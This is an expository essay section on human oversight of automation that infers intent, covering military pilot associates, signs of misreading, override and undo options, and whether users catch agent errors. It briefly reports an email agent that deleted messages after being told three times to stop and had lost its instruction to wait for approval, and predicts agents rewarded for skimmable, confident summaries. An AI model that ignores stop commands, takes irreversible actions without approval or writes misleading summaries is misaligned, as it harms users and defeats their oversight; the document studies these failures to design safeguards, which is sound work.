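The work grew out of the Air Force's Pilot's Associate, which aimed to give single-seat fighter pilots an electronic assistant. *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (Miller and Dorneich, 2006) recounts its history. In the mid-1980s, Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas each received a contract of about $40 million, and by 1991 both had demonstrated a full simulated mission. The Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, for two-pilot helicopters, cost nearly $80 million and ended in 1999 with a year of flight tests in a modified Apache. Both programmes inferred intent mainly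 by logical deduction from the mission plan and the aircraft's capabilities.

*User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller and Hannen, 1999) explains how the helicopter version worked. A network of tasks represented everything the crew could do in the aircraft and the different ways of doing it. The software compared the pilots' actions and outside events with the mission plan, and revised the list of active tasks when the crew seemed to be departing from the plan. For example, the sensors couldn't detect small-arms fire, but if a pilot began evasive manoeuvres and swung the weapons round, the software could infer that the crew had met an enemy.

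The estimate controlled what the pilots saw. When the software inferred contact with an enemy, it could replace navigation symbols with threat symbols and zoom the map in on the danger. A wrong inference could remove the route from the map of a crew who were only trying to fly past.

Earlier associates had given pilots no direct way to see or change the inferred intent. The helicopter had four small illuminated buttons on each pilot's instrument panel, which showed in words:

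- the inferred mission context
- the pilot's most important task
- the copilot's most important task
- the associate's own most important task

A pilot who disagreed could press a button to override the inferred task and enter another.

Eight pilots, in four crews, tested the associate in a simulator in early 1998, after about 25 hours of training each. Intent estimation covered only one task, the response to contact with an enemy. On a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always"), pilots gave it 4.15 for how often it correctly detected that intent. They gave it 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then", for how often it wrongly triggered when they meant to continue past the threat. They rated the usefulness of the four buttons between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5, although some complained of too little training with them.

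Pilots could switch off any of the associate's display functions, but all eight left them on throughout the full missions. Miller suggests that predictable behaviour and the buttons may have made pilots more tolerant of mistakes. That is plausible, but the pilots compared the whole associate with no associate, so the test can't isolate the effect of the buttons. The paper reports the pilots' opinions, not how many wrong estimates they caught.

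Looking back on the programmes, Miller and Dorneich advised designers of later systems to "beware relying too heavily on inferred operator state or intent". They present this as personal opinion, but Miller had worked on associates for 17 years. They argue that people responsible for a dangerous task resent losing control of it, and that automation is rarely trustworthy enough to justify taking that control away. They consider an off switch alone too crude, so they also suggest letting people approve a change in advance, telling them about changes before or after they happen, and giving them a quick way back to the previous display.

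*Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) describes a later German associate for helicopter crews that was designed to intervene less, leaving the crew alone for as long as possible. If the crew neglects an important task, the associate first draws their attention to it. If they are overloaded, it simplifies the work. It takes over only when they can't cope and the risk is high.

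Military pilots reviewed 45 of the associate's interventions in a simulator. They found 87 percent useful, but clearly understood what kind of help they were getting in only 78 percent. Brand and Schulte conclude that the associate should be more transparent, for instance by announcing beforehand which tasks it will take over. If the crew hasn't done a planned task in time, the associate treats it as neglected, so a pilot who skipped the task on purpose would need to know what the associate is about to do.

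### Signs of a breakdown

People working together can often tell that something has gone wrong before they know what it is. Holder describes a 2007 training package by Spiker and colleagues that taught small army teams to monitor one another for signs that their shared understanding was breaking down. Three of these signs also apply to shared control:

- **Repeated messages.** The user keeps pushing the joystick in the same direction, or types "stop" a second time.
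- **Long silences.** The user gives no input, or an inbox agent sends no updates all afternoon.
- **Unexpected behaviour.** The arm swings away from everything on the table, or the user suddenly pushes against it.

Each sign can have a harmless cause, so the signs are better as reasons to check than as proof of a misreading.

A machine can respond to some signs of a misreading without working out what the person wants. At Nagoya, the first officer pushed against the autopilots for half a minute, and Summer Yue told her email agent three times to stop. A rule that made the automation pause after sustained resistance or a repeated command would have applied in both cases. An aircraft's automation would have to pause safely, for example by stopping any further trimming and sounding a loud warning.

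Spiker and colleagues also taught teams to intervene before understanding broke down. Their training software showed what each member was working on and whether that task was under way, finished, on hold or delegated. The helicopter's four buttons served much the same purpose for two pilots and a machine.

### Override, undo, restate or take over

Once someone notices a misreading, they can respond in several ways, which fix different things:

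| Response | What it changes | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Override the machine | What it is doing now | The wrong estimate remains, so the machine may try again |
| Undo the action | The result | Some actions are irreversible, and the machine still lacks the right goal |
| Restate the goal | The estimate | It takes time, and fails if the machine can't represent the goal |
| Take back control | Who does the task | The person loses the help and inherits whatever state the machine has left |

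If the arm is moving slowly towards the cup but the user wants the tissue, saying "the tissue" is the best response because it corrects the misread goal. Naming the object won't work if the user wants a pen that isn't in the goal set, so in that case the user should take control. If an agent is deleting emails, the user should stop it first, then restore the messages, and only then explain what they wanted.

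Taking control can be the most dangerous response when the machine has been working against the person. At Nagoya, switching off the autopilots left the tailplane where they had moved it. Before handing back control, a machine should therefore undo any such adjustment if there is time, and otherwise report what it has left in place.

### Whether people catch the errors

All four responses require someone to notice the problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that software agents make this increasingly unlikely. The user has to pursue their own goal while checking the agent's plans, tool calls and results, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. People take shortcuts, such as clicking through repeated requests for approval. Experienced programmers have also treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and assumed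 that code was correct because it passed its tests.

Long use may then weaken a person's ability to check the assistant's work. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an "irony of automation" that the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train agents on user approval as a sign of success, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make later errors harder to catch.

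The paper reviews other research and takes a position, but reports no new experiment. Some of the evidence for lost skills comes from self-reports and from people writing essays with chatbots. The feedback loop is a prediction. The paper also answers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It notes that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions. This difference shows why adapting may be harder, but not that people will fail to adapt.

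Loss of skill should also matter less for misreadings than for other errors. A programmer out of practice may miss a subtle bug, but someone who wants the tissue needs no expertise to see that the arm is bringing the cup. They still have to be looking, so the argument about attention applies in full. Expertise does matter when the misreading is hidden in technical work, such as a database change that deletes records the user wanted to keep.

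Organisations can measure users' attention directly. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the user catches. Someone who misses most of them may need a break or a change of task. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the results to judge staff. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well they intervene and whether they recover, instead of treating an approval button as oversight.

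### Making errors easier to catch

Because people may not catch every misreading in time, designers can make it possible to correct one that is noticed late. An inbox agent can archive messages instead of deleting them and hold each reply for ten minutes before sending it. A robotic arm can stop just above an object before gripping it. When an action can't be undone, the agent has to check with the user first because, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out, asking afterward only notifies them.

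Users can also catch more errors when they have fewer requests to check. Suppose an agent requests 200 approvals a day, four of which involve a misreading, and a tired user catches 30 percent of those, or 1.2 a day. If the agent requests only 20 approvals, including three of the four misreadings, and the user now catches 90 percent of the misreadings they see, they will catch 2.7 a day. At these rates, the user catches more misreadings with fewer requests as long as the 20 include more than a third of the misreadings.

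An agent that chose those 20 by its own uncertainty could easily miss that target, since the machine in the pen example was 96 percent sure of the wrong goal. It is safer to choose which actions to check by how much harm they could do and how hard they would be to reverse. Mitchell and colleagues recommend setting limits on what an agent may do without approval, and letting it finish a coherent piece of work so the user can review related changes together. This timing suits an afternoon's archiving, but the review would come too late for emails the agent has already sent.

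The user also needs to see what the machine has inferred. Liu and colleagues note that with ordinary assistance, people notice a misreading only after the arm has moved well away from the path they wanted, and then have to make a large correction. Legible motion should shorten that delay, but an inbox agent has no movement to watch. It could instead display its current goal and the user's standing instructions, as the helicopter displayed its inferred tasks.

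Such a display would have given Yue a chance to see that her instruction to wait for approval had disappeared. But a missing line is easy to overlook, especially for someone who remembers giving the instruction and assumes it still applies. For a rule that important, the email software could block every deletion until the user approves it, so that the rule would still apply after the agent had lost the instruction.
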